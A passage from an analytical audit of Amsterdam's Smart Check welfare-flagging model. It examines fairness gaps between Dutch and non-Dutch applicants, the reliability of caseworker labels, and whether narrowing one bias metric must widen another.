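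Alternatively, the staff's judgments may have produced the pattern. In both the pilot and the caseworkers' earlier process, wrong flags fell more often on Dutch nationals and women, and staff decided which flags were wrong. If they confirmed suspicions about non-Dutch applicants more readily, Dutch applicants would appear to receive more wrong flags whether the model or caseworkers did the flagging. The first model's lower false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants fits this explanation, but it would also fit if suspicions about non-Dutch applicants were more often right. To distinguish the two, the city would need new readers to judge the flagged applications without seeing the applicant's nationality.

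A comparison with caseworkers during the pilot would also have helped. Lighthouse Reports says this was impossible because the model had fully replaced the first screening. But according to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed each application at the same time. If those reviews exist, they would show whether caseworkers and the model suspected the same people.

### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

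Lighthouse Reports calls the growth of the false discovery gap "mathematically guaranteed". It says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another when the groups' base rates differ. The theorems behind this claim show only that an imperfect classifier cannot make every gap exactly zero when base rates differ, which does not rule out making every gap smaller.

Suppose a better model wrongly flagged 10 fewer non-Dutch applicants than the first model did, and correctly flagged 100 of the 418 investigation-worthy Dutch applicants whom the first model missed. The labels, and so the base rates, would stay the same.

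| Gap between the groups, in points | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 10.8 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4.0 | 1.1 |

All five gaps shrink. This requires more accurate predictions, which the city may not have been able to get from 15 facts about each applicant. If it could only move thresholds, it would probably have faced a trade-off, because raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would usually make their flags even more accurate and so widen the false discovery gap. The journalists' finding about the reweighted model therefore accurately describes what happened, but a model's owner cannot use mathematics to justify not looking for a better model. No theorem requires a correction for nationality to harm the parents, either.

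### An audit report on the first model

The published figures are enough to draft a report on the model as it stood before reweighting:

- **System and decision.** Smart Check flags welfare applications for investigation when their score exceeds 0.56. A flag is a burden.
- **Intended outcome.** The city wants to find applications that would lead it to pay a benefit unlawfully.
- **Source of the labels.** City staff judged whether each application was investigation-worthy. The city considers these judgments open to interpretation, and no second panel has checked them.
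- **People covered.** The figures probably describe past investigations, which caseworkers selected. They do not describe all applicants.
- **Group sizes.** The auditor inferred 345 non-Dutch and 1,599 Dutch applicants from rounded percentages. Larger groups would also fit and would give narrower intervals.

A positive gap means the rate is higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. The last column gives the smallest number of wrong labels that would close or reverse the gap.

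| Metric | Uses labels? | Gap in points (95% interval) | Label errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | No | 18.5 (13 to 24) | No label error can change it |
| False positive rate | Yes | 18.0 (9 to 27) | 34 of the 61 non-Dutch flags recorded as wrong were right |
| True positive rate | Yes | 14.8 (7 to 22) | 55 of the 122 non-Dutch flags recorded as right were wrong |
| Wrongly flagged share | Yes, for flagged people | 4.0 (−0.4 to 8.3) | 14 of the 61 non-Dutch flags recorded as wrong were right |
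| False discovery rate | Yes, for flagged people | −6.3 (−14 to 2) | 12 of the 122 non-Dutch flags recorded as right were wrong |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, even among people whom staff considered not worth investigating. The disparity within this group would remain even if staff had the bias critics feared and wrongly marked some non-Dutch applicants as investigation-worthy. Correcting those labels could lower the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants to 27% at best, still above the 26% for Dutch applicants. The gap could close only if a quarter of the non-Dutch applicants whom staff labelled not worth investigating did deserve investigation.

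The evidence is too weak to conclude that the model's flags were less accurate for Dutch applicants. The measured gap is within the margin of error, and it would also appear if staff were slightly too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants. The city's own metric is also inconclusive, because its interval just includes zero.

Several things remain untested:

- **The labels.** Two readers who cannot see nationality should judge the 183 flagged non-Dutch applications again, along with a sample of flagged Dutch ones and of unflagged applications from both groups.
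- **Combinations of characteristics.** The tests took one characteristic at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could pass them and still discriminate against women with a migration background.
- **Dutch citizens with a migration background.** The tests divided people by citizenship, so the children of migrants who hold Dutch passports count as Dutch.
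- **Similar applicants.** Nobody has published selection rates for Dutch and non-Dutch people in comparable circumstances. A paired test that changed only nationality would find nothing, because the model does not use nationality.
- **People whom nobody investigated.** The training data contain no outcomes for them.
- **The totals themselves.** The journalists had to trust the city's calculations. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test records.
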